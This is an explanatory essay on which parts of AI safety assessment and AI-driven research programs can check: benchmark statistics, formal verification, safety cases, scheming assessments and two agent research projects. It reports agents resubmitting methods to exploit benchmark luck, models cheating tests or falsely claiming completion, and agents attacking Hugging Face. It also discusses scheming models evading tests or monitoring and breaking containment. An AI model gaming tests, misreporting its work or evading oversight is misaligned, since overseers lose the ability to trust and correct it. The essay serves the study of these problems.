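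Average scores have the same problem. The benchmarks in the August study have about 200 test examples each. If 150 methods left a model's true accuracy at 50%, the luckiest would typically score about 59%, again assuming independent errors. This much luck couldn't explain most of the gains in the study, especially since a method had to improve on several benchmarks at once. But it could easily change the order of the leading methods, and the agents that resubmitted unchanged methods were trying to exploit it.

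Results can also vary widely between complete attempts at a research task. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, reports one task on which an agent's best score in three attempts was 80.4 but its average was 30.8.

If a team fixes its list of 150 methods before seeing any scores, it can correct the bound by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by 150. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for the bound when there are no failures, which can be used at this stricter level. With no failures in 1,000 prompts, the bound rises from 0.3% to about 0.8%. A cryptographic record of every run would help readers confirm that the number of methods was 150.

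However, agents use each score to decide what to try next instead of working from a fixed list, and the correction can then fail badly. On a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, an agent could use the trick from the first study and change one answer at a time. After 1,001 submissions it would know every answer, and its next submission would be perfect. Correcting for about 1,000 attempts would put its error rate on new questions at no more than about 1%, but it could still be guessing on those questions and get half of them wrong. The August study made this particular trick much harder by requiring agents to submit trained models instead of lists of answers.

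Fresh data solves the problem without any correction. Once the team has made its final choice, it draws 1,000 new prompts from the same source and tests the chosen model once. If there are no failures, the bound is 0.3% again, however many methods the agents tried. With one failure, it is about 0.5%. But if the team changes the model because of a bad result and repeats the test, those prompts are no longer fresh.

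In the main August experiments, the researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose which methods to examine further, and Petri as the fresh test. A smaller experiment had no fresh test. In it, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 had used Petri scores to choose among more than 50 attempts, so its 65% is probably somewhat too high. An independent test would give a better comparison.

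### From a lower score to a more honest model

Even a perfect estimate of a benchmark score doesn't show what the benchmark measures. The deception benchmarks come from MASK, which uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. In the paper's illustration, a model that believes the capital of Australia is Canberra gives a different answer when a user offers a $200 tip for the answer they want to hear.

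This is a reasonable test of one kind of dishonesty. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose a held-out benchmark that tests the same kind, and treat lying on instruction as a separate problem. Strong results on both benchmarks therefore don't show that the model would refuse an instruction to lie. They also don't cover true but misleading statements, or information the model withholds.

A model might also improve its score without becoming more honest. According to one of the human proposals, a model that becomes vague even in response to neutral questions may look safer, because it has no clear belief to contradict. The proposal includes checks for this, and the agents' winning method trains the model to keep giving definite answers to neutral questions. Someone had to recognise the problem before they could write a check for it.

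Chen and colleagues inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark, partly to confirm that the labels were correct and the test provoked the intended behaviour. Such a check can reveal a badly designed benchmark, but 25 correct labels are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 11%. Deciding whether a response counts as deception also takes judgement, and more examples wouldn't settle a disagreement about the definition.

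The agents can't resolve such questions if their only task is to raise the score. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports that its agent never questioned the metric it was optimizing, partly because its designers let it change only the training settings. People had to look at the results between runs and add competing measures when the agent focused too narrowly on one.

In the August study, people likewise decided which behaviours to test, and choosing both the behaviours and the benchmarks was a fuzzy task that depended on their judgement. The benchmarks then measured whether each fix worked without relying on a fallible person, and Chen and colleagues argue that this makes such work comparatively safe to automate. However, the benchmarks can't include failures that nobody has noticed yet, and the study didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training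 on other tasks.

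## The claim that an AI system is safe to deploy

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs more than good scores on tests of ten kinds of misbehaviour. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers support that kind of decision with a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for advanced AI, where the argument has to show that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer might show that the system isn't capable of causing one. If it is, the developer has to argue that it won't, or that safeguards would stop it.

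Some researchers want the core of this argument to be a proof. Others expect it to depend on judgements that people make badly.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) takes the most ambitious formal position. The paper, whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system that recognises a test could also behave well only during the test. The paper compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

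"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows, with a certificate that others can audit, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The world model is needed because harm depends on what happens after the system produces an output. A specification for a GPU kernel doesn't need one because it concerns only inputs and outputs.

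Suppose a neural network controls the heater in a tank that must stay below 90°C. In the world model, the temperature rises by at most 2°C a minute when the heater is on and doesn't rise when it is off. A few lines of ordinary code read the thermometer every minute and, if the reading is 85°C or more, keep the heater off for the next minute, whatever the network outputs. The temperature stays below 87°C for the minute after a reading below 85°C, and it can't rise in the minute after a reading of 85°C or more. A tank that starts below 87°C therefore never reaches 87°C.

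Nobody has to understand the network, because the proof relies only on the code around it. The rule "at most 2°C" also covers every slower rate, so the model can be correct without being exact. Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest treating people the same way, by listing a range of things a person might do and having the verifier check the system against all of them.

The definition accepts a proof that harm never happens, but it also accepts weaker guarantees, either an upper limit on the probability of harm or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate with enough computation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component. World models run from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1, and a model proved to be a sound simplification of physics is at level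 4. The highest-ranked specification encodes everything people might want in all contexts.

The proposed applications vary just as widely. In one, an AI system translates a program from C to Rust, and the specification requires that the two programs be equivalent and that the Rust version lack certain security flaws. This is similar to the work on GPU kernels. In another, a system diagnoses diseases, and the world model represents the human body.

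### What the ARIA programme has changed

Dalrymple also directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies what the system does.

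In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without the programme's help. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools. It then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. A safer way to deploy AI reduces the risk much less if anyone can use an equally powerful model without it.

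Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, an American military research programme, set a precedent with verified software that withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

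The programme is due to end in late 2027, and its main product, an open-source toolkit for producing and checking proofs with AI agents, is still under development. One funded team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. The programme's emphasis has moved from guarantees about a powerful AI system to guarantees about what such systems produce. A proof that a firewall works would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that the model that wrote the firewall is safe to deploy.

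Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, what people must still take on trust will increasingly be the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore develops tools that help people audit these, for example by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions.

### The gap between the model and the world

The proof about the tank is useless if the thermometer sticks at 60°C. The reasoning is still valid, but the world model doesn't allow for a faulty thermometer. Andrew Dickson develops this objection in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024). Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs within its landing software would not make the software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that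 attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If those figures applied to a new mission, perfect software would reduce its chance of failure only from 50% to about 40%.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps when the model is right, then the system is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At one step a minute, the tank takes 525,600 steps a year. The guarantee for the year is then about 59% if ε is one in a million, and about 99.95% if ε is one in a billion.

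The formula is sound, but ε has to come from evidence. Engineers would need about three billion fault-free minutes to support an ε of one in a billion per minute, by the 3/n rule for tests without a failure. That is a year of records from 5,700 similar tanks, and the estimate would hold only if faults did not become more common.

For many of the threats that worry AI researchers, nobody has an adequate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting the risk that a machine for making DNA produces something harmful, but Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data about the body's initial state. Researchers at Google mapped about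 a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer two general replies. The first is that an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if it predicted the world well, so accurate models must be possible. But the system's predictions might come from a network that nobody can interpret, which would put its world model at level 1 on their scale. Good predictions about one course of action are also enough for a successful plan but not for a safety proof, which has to cover all of them. The second reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes these explicit, so false ones are easier to find if people check.

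A narrower guarantee avoids much of the problem. A comment published with Dickson's essay points out that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. The machine's software could compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and reject any match. Proving that the software always does this doesn't require a model of the human body, but the proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. Other proposals of this kind include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

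Dickson accepts that verified software is useful but objects to stronger claims about physical outcomes. He overstates his case when he suggests that advocates mostly expect failure rates of zero, since the 2024 definition allows a limit above zero on the probability of harm. But such a limit depends on the world model as much as a proof does.

### Specifying harm

Even a perfect world model wouldn't provide a specification of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to tell what a large network believes. A proxy such as a list of forbidden topics might work in ordinary use but fail when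 a capable system searches for advice that scores well on it.

The behaviour of a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than that of its parts. An engineer can require a car to keep a certain distance from every object, even though nobody can formally define what makes an image show a pedestrian. This works because a car has a limited job. A general assistant has no single outcome to measure, because its tasks may range from writing code to discussing a medical decision.

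Developers could build only narrow systems with clear specifications, but companies sell general assistants because customers want them. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to write verified software but thinks such software can't compete as a replacement for generally capable AI.

A user also needs to know that a proof applies to the system they are using. Dickson notes that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether it is the one described in the proof. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems and suggests building on zero-knowledge proofs. A developer could use them here much as they would to prove a benchmark score.

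### Weighing the evidence

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider how developers might assess a frontier model without an adequate world model or specification. In the plan they examine, AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, and each generation helps to produce an *overall safety assessment* of the next. This is an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). It could take the form of a safety case, a risk report or one expert's judgement. If the estimated risk is low enough, the developer deploys the new agent.

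Bowkis and colleagues argue that this process could produce a convincing but badly mistaken assessment even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Much of their argument concerns two tasks that people do poorly.

The first is judging how much researchers can infer about a new model from indirect evidence. They can't safely give the model a real opportunity to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they measure its honesty on tests, look for warning signs in its internal activity, or study smaller models deliberately trained to misbehave.

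Assessors also have to combine the results of studies that may share methods and assumptions. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes, and human reviewers may miss the same problems. An assessor who treats the studies as independent will be too confident, even if every study describes its own uncertainty correctly.

People have misjudged bodies of evidence before. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists could correct this mistake because they could keep testing the idea, but a developer that wrongly decides a dangerous model is safe may not get the chance to correct its error.

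### Ten favourable studies

A made-up example shows how much a shared assumption can matter. A developer starts with a 20% probability that a new model is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. Ten studies then give favourable results, each twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the studies are independent, each result halves the odds, so the final odds are 1 to 4,096, a probability of about 0.02%.

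Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model can't distinguish a test from real use. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that this is false, whether or not the model is scheming. If the assumption is false, a scheming model passes all ten studies. If it is true, a scheming model has an independent 50% chance of passing each one. A model that isn't scheming always passes. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten is therefore

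0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

Multiplying the initial odds of 0.25 by 0.101 gives odds of about 0.025, or a probability of about 2.5%. This is about 100 times the figure for independent studies.

| Evidence | Remaining probability of scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 0.02% |
| Ten studies with a shared assumption that has a 10% chance of being false | 2.46% |
| A hundred studies with the same shared assumption | 2.44% |
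| Two groups of five, each with its own separate assumption that has a 10% chance of being false | 0.41% |
| Ten studies with a shared assumption that has a 1% chance of being false | 0.27% |

Ninety more studies of the same kind make almost no difference. The developer would learn far more from a study that doesn't depend on the assumption, or from better evidence that the assumption is true.

The probability of scheming also depends on how the studies would turn out if the assumption were false. If a false assumption turned each study into a coin toss, ten favourable results would be strong evidence that the assumption was true, and the probability of scheming would be only about 0.03%. The 2.5% figure applies if the studies would come out favourably whatever the model's aims, which might happen if a scheming model recognised every test. It also assumes that the developer estimated the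 10% before seeing the results. If the developer still estimates 10% after seeing them, the probability of scheming is about 2.0%.

Lean could check this arithmetic, but it couldn't supply the 10% estimate. If the right number were 30%, the probability of scheming would be about 7%, so an error in the 10% estimate could outweigh everything the ten studies found.

Real evidence has many overlapping assumptions, and comparing studies two at a time may not reveal them. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records the first result, the second result and whether they match, any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that Bayesian belief networks, which map how claims and evidence depend on one another, could help. A program can calculate exactly what follows from such a map, but people have to decide which connections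 to include.

### Whether errors in AI research are harder to find

Human research also contains correlated mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues nevertheless expect errors in AI-made research to be harder to find, for five reasons:

- **Optimisation for approval.** Training with human feedback rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model that is taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.
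- **Shared origins.** Agents with the same weights and training are likely to share errors.
- **Volume.** Agents can produce more papers than people have time to read carefully, with more complicated connections between them.
- **Arguments beyond human understanding.** A solution for a very capable system might rely on concepts that no reviewer can follow.

Bowkis and colleagues support the argument partly with reports from AI companies. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but not that reviewers fail to notice it. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

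The argument about optimisation is strongest where human approval is the only test. If an agent's reward depends on a proof that Lean accepts or on a result from fresh data, the agent gains nothing by persuading a reviewer. But the assessment depends most on the judgement that a result is relevant to a new model's aims, and these checks don't cover that judgement.

Unfamiliar or shared mistakes could be easier to correct once someone knows about them. A search can find every file with a revealing name, and if 500 papers contain the same error, reviewers who find it once know what to look for in the rest. A developer could use models from several companies to reduce shared errors, although those models may have learned from much of the same text. Agents can easily repeat studies, but repetition doesn't help with an assumption that all the studies share.

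It is not yet known whether AI-made errors are harder to find than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could help answer this. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI assistance. For a fair comparison, the second team would also have to search human-written papers with known errors.

They see two main ways to make agents more reliable at these judgements, and neither is ready. Developers could train agents on easier tasks, but they would have to predict how well the skill transfers to harder tasks that they can't grade. Or they could divide a hard judgement into easier ones, as in debate, but existing methods don't include a way to recombine answers that are correlated probabilities. Another suggestion is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that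 people have fewer papers to check and fewer correlations to consider. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, to measure how much information they preserved.

### Claims that are unsafe to test

Charlie Griffin's note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), explains why ordinary trial and error may not fix these problems. Researchers often have to choose between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct way to learn whether it works, but the drug may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effect on people.

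A company can test whether an AI system is more productive by trying it on real work and measuring the profit. A failure may cost money or cause legal trouble, but the company can learn from it and try again. Even the answer to a vague question, such as whether a research idea is good, eventually affects something the company can measure. Griffin claims that this feedback is fairly safe to collect, not that the resulting system is safe.

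Alignment researchers can't deploy a misaligned superintelligent system and then correct its weights after a catastrophe. To test directly whether a model would disable its monitoring if it could get away with it, they would have to give it a real chance to succeed. A simulated chance is safer, but the result is informative only if the model believes the situation is real. Releasing the model gradually, starting with tasks where it can do little damage, would reveal many ordinary faults, but a scheming model could wait for a better opportunity.

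A proof could in principle cover a situation that is too dangerous to create, which is part of the appeal of guaranteed safe AI. But a proof about a general model would need a world model and a specification, and both are missing. For Griffin, the main uncertainty is whether alignment researchers can find tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback. If they can't, automated research might improve AI capabilities faster than safety, even if the alignment problem has a solution.

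### Parts of a safety case that a program could check

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigations.

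Even if nobody can specify what makes a model safe, several of these safeguards have precise properties that a program could check.

| Part of the safety case | What a program could check | What people still have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | The network settings permit no route from the training environment to the internet | The settings match the real network, and the software and hardware enforce them |
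| Records of agents' actions | Nobody has altered a transcript since the system stored it | The system recorded everything relevant |
| Automatic pause | A run stops if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time | The monitor raises an alert when it should |
| Monitoring | The monitor detects a certain share of planted incidents | Real incidents resemble the planted ones |
| Internal review | Every required reviewer has signed the current version | The reviewers understood it and judged it well |
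| Alignment training | The model gets a certain score on a fixed set of tests | The score reflects how the model will behave elsewhere |

Containment can be proved with a certificate. Suppose the training environment can connect to a cache of web pages but not directly to the internet. If the cache can fetch new pages on request, the environment can still reach the internet through it. A program can check for such routes by listing the training environment and every machine reachable from it, directly or through others. If the internet isn't on the list, the list is the certificate. A small verifier only has to confirm that the list includes the training environment and excludes the internet, and that no permitted connection leads from a machine on the list to one outside it. The verifier checks only recorded connections, so if an engineer forgot to record the cache's connection to the internet,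 it could accept the certificate even though the route exists.

Attempts to break out can reveal such omissions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends attacking its own environments with versions of the models in training, and attacking every service those models could reach, including an internet cache. OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them.

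Developers can check the automatic pause with a *model checker*, a program that goes through every possible sequence of events in a simplified version of a system. It could check that an overdue alert always stops the run, even if two alerts arrive together or someone acknowledges an alert just as time runs out. Measuring how well the monitor detects misbehaviour requires a statistical test. If the monitor detects all of 300 independent planted incidents, developers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of incidents of that kind.

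OpenAI's operational practices address weaknesses that a program can't detect. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, reports that another team member must write a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the safety case and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to respond, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must begin its plan for pausing all affected runs. A program could support this rule by recording which claims depend on which evidence and identifying every conclusion that has lost its support, but it couldn't determine whether the remaining evidence was enough.

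The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at every stage from training to public release, and several layers of protection in case one fails. The company wrote that the July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face had shown why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. But layers can share a weakness. If four safeguards each fail 10% of the time independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. If one skill lets a model defeat all four in 1% of cases, the combined failure rate is at least 1%.

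InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a further OpenAI proposal, made in December, that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. The level would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that results from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. For the first threshold, OpenAI proposes that the criteria focus on how well people can monitor the model. It says monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

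## How much of a research project can be checked

A kernel, a theorem or a benchmark score comes out of a longer project, in which somebody chose a question, picked a method and decided what the result meant. Agents did most of the work in two projects from the summer of 2026, which show how much of that process a program can check. One project produced theorems that Lean accepted, and the other produced two papers that expert reviewers rejected.

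### A new method and its proof

*A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta, 2026) presents AutoOPT, a set of tools and instructions that an agent uses to search for the fastest gradient-based method for a given class of functions. In the paper's first example, the functions are convex with a smoothly changing slope, and the goal is to get the slope as close to zero as possible at the point reached after N steps.

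The agent first interviews the researcher about the problem and writes out the mathematics. Once the researcher approves it, the agent writes code to search for the best step sizes. The class contains infinitely many functions, but a method's result depends only on a function's values and slopes at the points the method visits and at the minimum. Those values and slopes must satisfy a finite list of inequalities, so a solver can compute the worst case. The solver also finds a weight for each inequality. The weighted inequalities add up to a proof that no function in the class gives a worse result, so the weights are a certificate. The solver can adjust the step sizes and the certificate together to get the best guarantee.

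This produced step sizes for each N from 1 to 25, but only as lists of numbers. A language model then looked for a formula to fit every N. It also rewrote the method to use little memory and turned the certificate into a more conventional proof, which tracks a quantity that never increases from one step to the next.

At this stage the formula and proof were only candidates. The agent wrote them in Lean, in 22 files with 7,384 lines, and the proof passed Lean's check. The Comparator tool confirmed which statements the project proves and which axioms it uses, and the researchers confirmed that the statements match those in the paper. They did all this on a laptop with a $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription.

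For a function with L = 1 and a starting point at distance 1 from the minimum, the new method guarantees a squared slope of at most about 0.0048 after six steps, compared with about 0.0156 under the standard guarantee for the best earlier scheme. For long runs, the improvement is a factor of about 1.35. A second example, which took 38 files and 7,985 lines, gives a formula for a method that researchers had known only as numbers.

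The Lean theorems don't prove that the new method is the best possible. Kim and colleagues have a numerical certificate of that for N up to 5. For N from 6 to 25, they know only that small changes to the step sizes don't improve the method. Older theorems show that no method can beat the 1/N⁴ rate, but they don't rule out a smaller constant. The paper also includes two remarks without detailed proofs or Lean versions, which readers could supposedly obtain by running AutoOPT themselves. Kim and colleagues recommend labelling every claim in such a paper as human-verified, formally verified, verified by a language model, supported by numerical evidence or conjectured.

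AutoOPT also started with an unusually convenient question, because "fastest" already had an exact definition and researchers had spent more than a decade developing the numerical technique. AutoOPT doesn't yet handle stochastic methods, which use a random sample of the data at each step and are the usual way to train neural networks.

### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the original authors could grade the results as expert reviewers.

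For each of two research questions, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs and web access. The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The second was how to detect, without knowing the correct answers, that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

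The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faults on rented GPUs and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to repair a bug in the software that ran the agents, but the agents did the rest of the engineering themselves. Most of the study's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They considered the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents abandoned promising ones after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few ways to detect lost accuracy from a model's internal activity, then concluded that no such signal would help, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap".

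Rerunning the code would not have exposed these problems. The agents supplied code to reproduce their results, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. But reproducing every number in the paper would still leave the original question unanswered.

A program could have caught some of the other failures. Both papers exceeded a nine-page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been told to get. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Fixing these faults would have made the papers eligible for review but wouldn't have changed their conclusions.

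Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The agents had less than a week, compared with the months the original authors had spent, and had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. Some of the researchers who ran the study are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, the team repeated the tabular-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures.

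### The checks available at each step

The table below uses the four grades of trust: proof, re-execution, a statistical test, and judgement.

| Step | AutoOPT | The two rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Judgement | Judgement |
| Stating it precisely | Judgement, when the researcher approves the mathematics | Judgement |
| Choosing an approach | Judgement, mostly by the people who built AutoOPT | Judgement |
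| Running the computations | Re-execution | Re-execution |
| Finding a candidate answer | No separate check needed, because Lean checks the result | Judgement about which experiments to run and which ideas to drop |
| Establishing the main claim | Proof of the guarantee, and numerical evidence that the method is the best | A statistical test, if the data suit the question |
| Matching the evidence to the claim | Judgement | Judgement |
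| Deciding why the result matters | Judgement | Judgement |

The projects differ most in the search for an answer. The language model in AutoOPT could guess a formula by any means, because a wrong guess would have failed in Lean. When the other agents dropped an idea too early, no later step brought it back, and this affected all their later work.

AutoOPT also leaves less to the agent's judgement because experts made many of the decisions when they designed it. This helps if many projects can use the same design, but a researcher with an unusual question would have to make those decisions again.

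### Estimating the share

Two projects can't show what share of the field a program could check. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores. Their paper lists 15 earlier evaluations and demonstrations of AI doing research, and 12 use automatic scoring. That share partly reflects what is easy to evaluate. "Verifiable" in such work usually means only that a program can assign a score, which is weaker than formal checkability.

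An invented budget for a 100-hour empirical project shows how much the answer depends on what counts as a check.

| Activity | Hours | Hours a proof could cover | Hours a proof or re-execution could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question and reading earlier work | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Designing experiments | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing and debugging code | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Running experiments | 10 | 0 | 10 |
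| Analysing results | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Writing the paper | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 45 |

If a third of the code has a precise specification, such as a reference program, and a third of the analysis is routine calculation, then proofs could cover 10% of the work. Adding re-execution would raise the share to 45%.

Suppose a theoretical project of the same length spends half its time on proofs that Lean could check. If such projects make up 10% to 30% of the field and the rest resemble the empirical one, proofs could cover 14% to 22% of the work. These figures are guesses, and better ones would require records of how researchers spend their time. The estimate is most sensitive to the share of code with a specification. If that share were two thirds, the range would rise to 23% to 29%.

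### The effect on speed

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 30 of them go on work that a program can check. In the best case, agents could do that work instantly and a verifier would confirm it at no cost. If the other 70 days of work take as long as before, the project becomes 100/70, or about 1.43, times as fast. In general, if f is the share of the work that becomes free, the speed-up is at most

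1 / (1 − f)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. At f = 0.14 the maximum speed-up is about 1.16, and at f = 0.22 it is about 1.28. A tenfold speed-up would require 90% of the work to take no time.

Even this estimate can be too high, because a person still has to check that the formal statements match the claims. If checking adds ten days to the example, the speed-up falls from 1.43 to 1.25.

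Agents also speed up work that nobody can formally check. If they halved the other 70 days of work, the project would take 35 days and be about 2.9 times as fast. Most of the extra speed would come from work that people trust on weaker grounds. The formula therefore gives the limit on how much formal checking alone can speed up research, and AI research as a whole could go faster.

*Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike's post from January 2026, gives a rough measure of the overall productivity gain from AI tools. In an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If they cared only about total output, the tools must have made the remaining staff at least 1.11 to 1.33 times as productive. The poll measures how useful managers found the tools, not whether anyone could check the work. Agents have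 also improved since then.

The formula also assumes that researchers keep the same mix of work. If experiments come to take almost no time, a team may run a hundred instead of five and get a better answer in the same time. But someone has to decide which of the hundred matter, so the team may spend more time on judgement.

The share may also differ between fields. Carlsmith notes that research on making AI more capable often has a clear number to improve. To use invented percentages, if automatic scoring meant that 60% of that work took no time, but only 30% of alignment research, capabilities research could become 2.5 times as fast and alignment research only 1.43 times as fast. A gap of this kind would leave alignment researchers less time to prepare for each new generation of models.

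### Using checkable research to improve judgement

Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly optimistic, because he thinks research that people can evaluate well can help them evaluate the rest. AI agents would first do a lot of alignment research that experiments or formal methods can test. Some of it would study evaluation, including how well AI assistance helps people find mistakes, how to detect scheming, and whether a model that behaves well on tasks with good checks also behaves well on tasks without them. People would then use the best of the resulting methods to judge conceptual research.

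For example, Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment with planted errors. If an AI critic helped reviewers find those errors, they would have some reason to use it on papers whose errors are unknown. The hard part is showing that success with planted errors carries over to real ones. Carlsmith himself doubts that such help could let typical online crowdworkers evaluate new work in string theory. He also warns that a scheming model might sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas, so its work would need stricter checks than an honest model's.

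The rejected papers offer a small test of this plan, because the agents could get reviews from other AI systems. A reviewing agent, which saw only the finished PDF, never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. It found many of the faults human experts later found, including the hand-picked personality traits and the overconfident negative conclusion.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide a reward for training better research agents. But both papers given to the reviewer they tested were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Finding out whether it can recognise good research would require testing it on strong papers too. It was also too lenient, usually giving a weak rejection where the experts gave a clear one, and it listed serious faults alongside many minor ones. The agents responded to its reviews mainly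 by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

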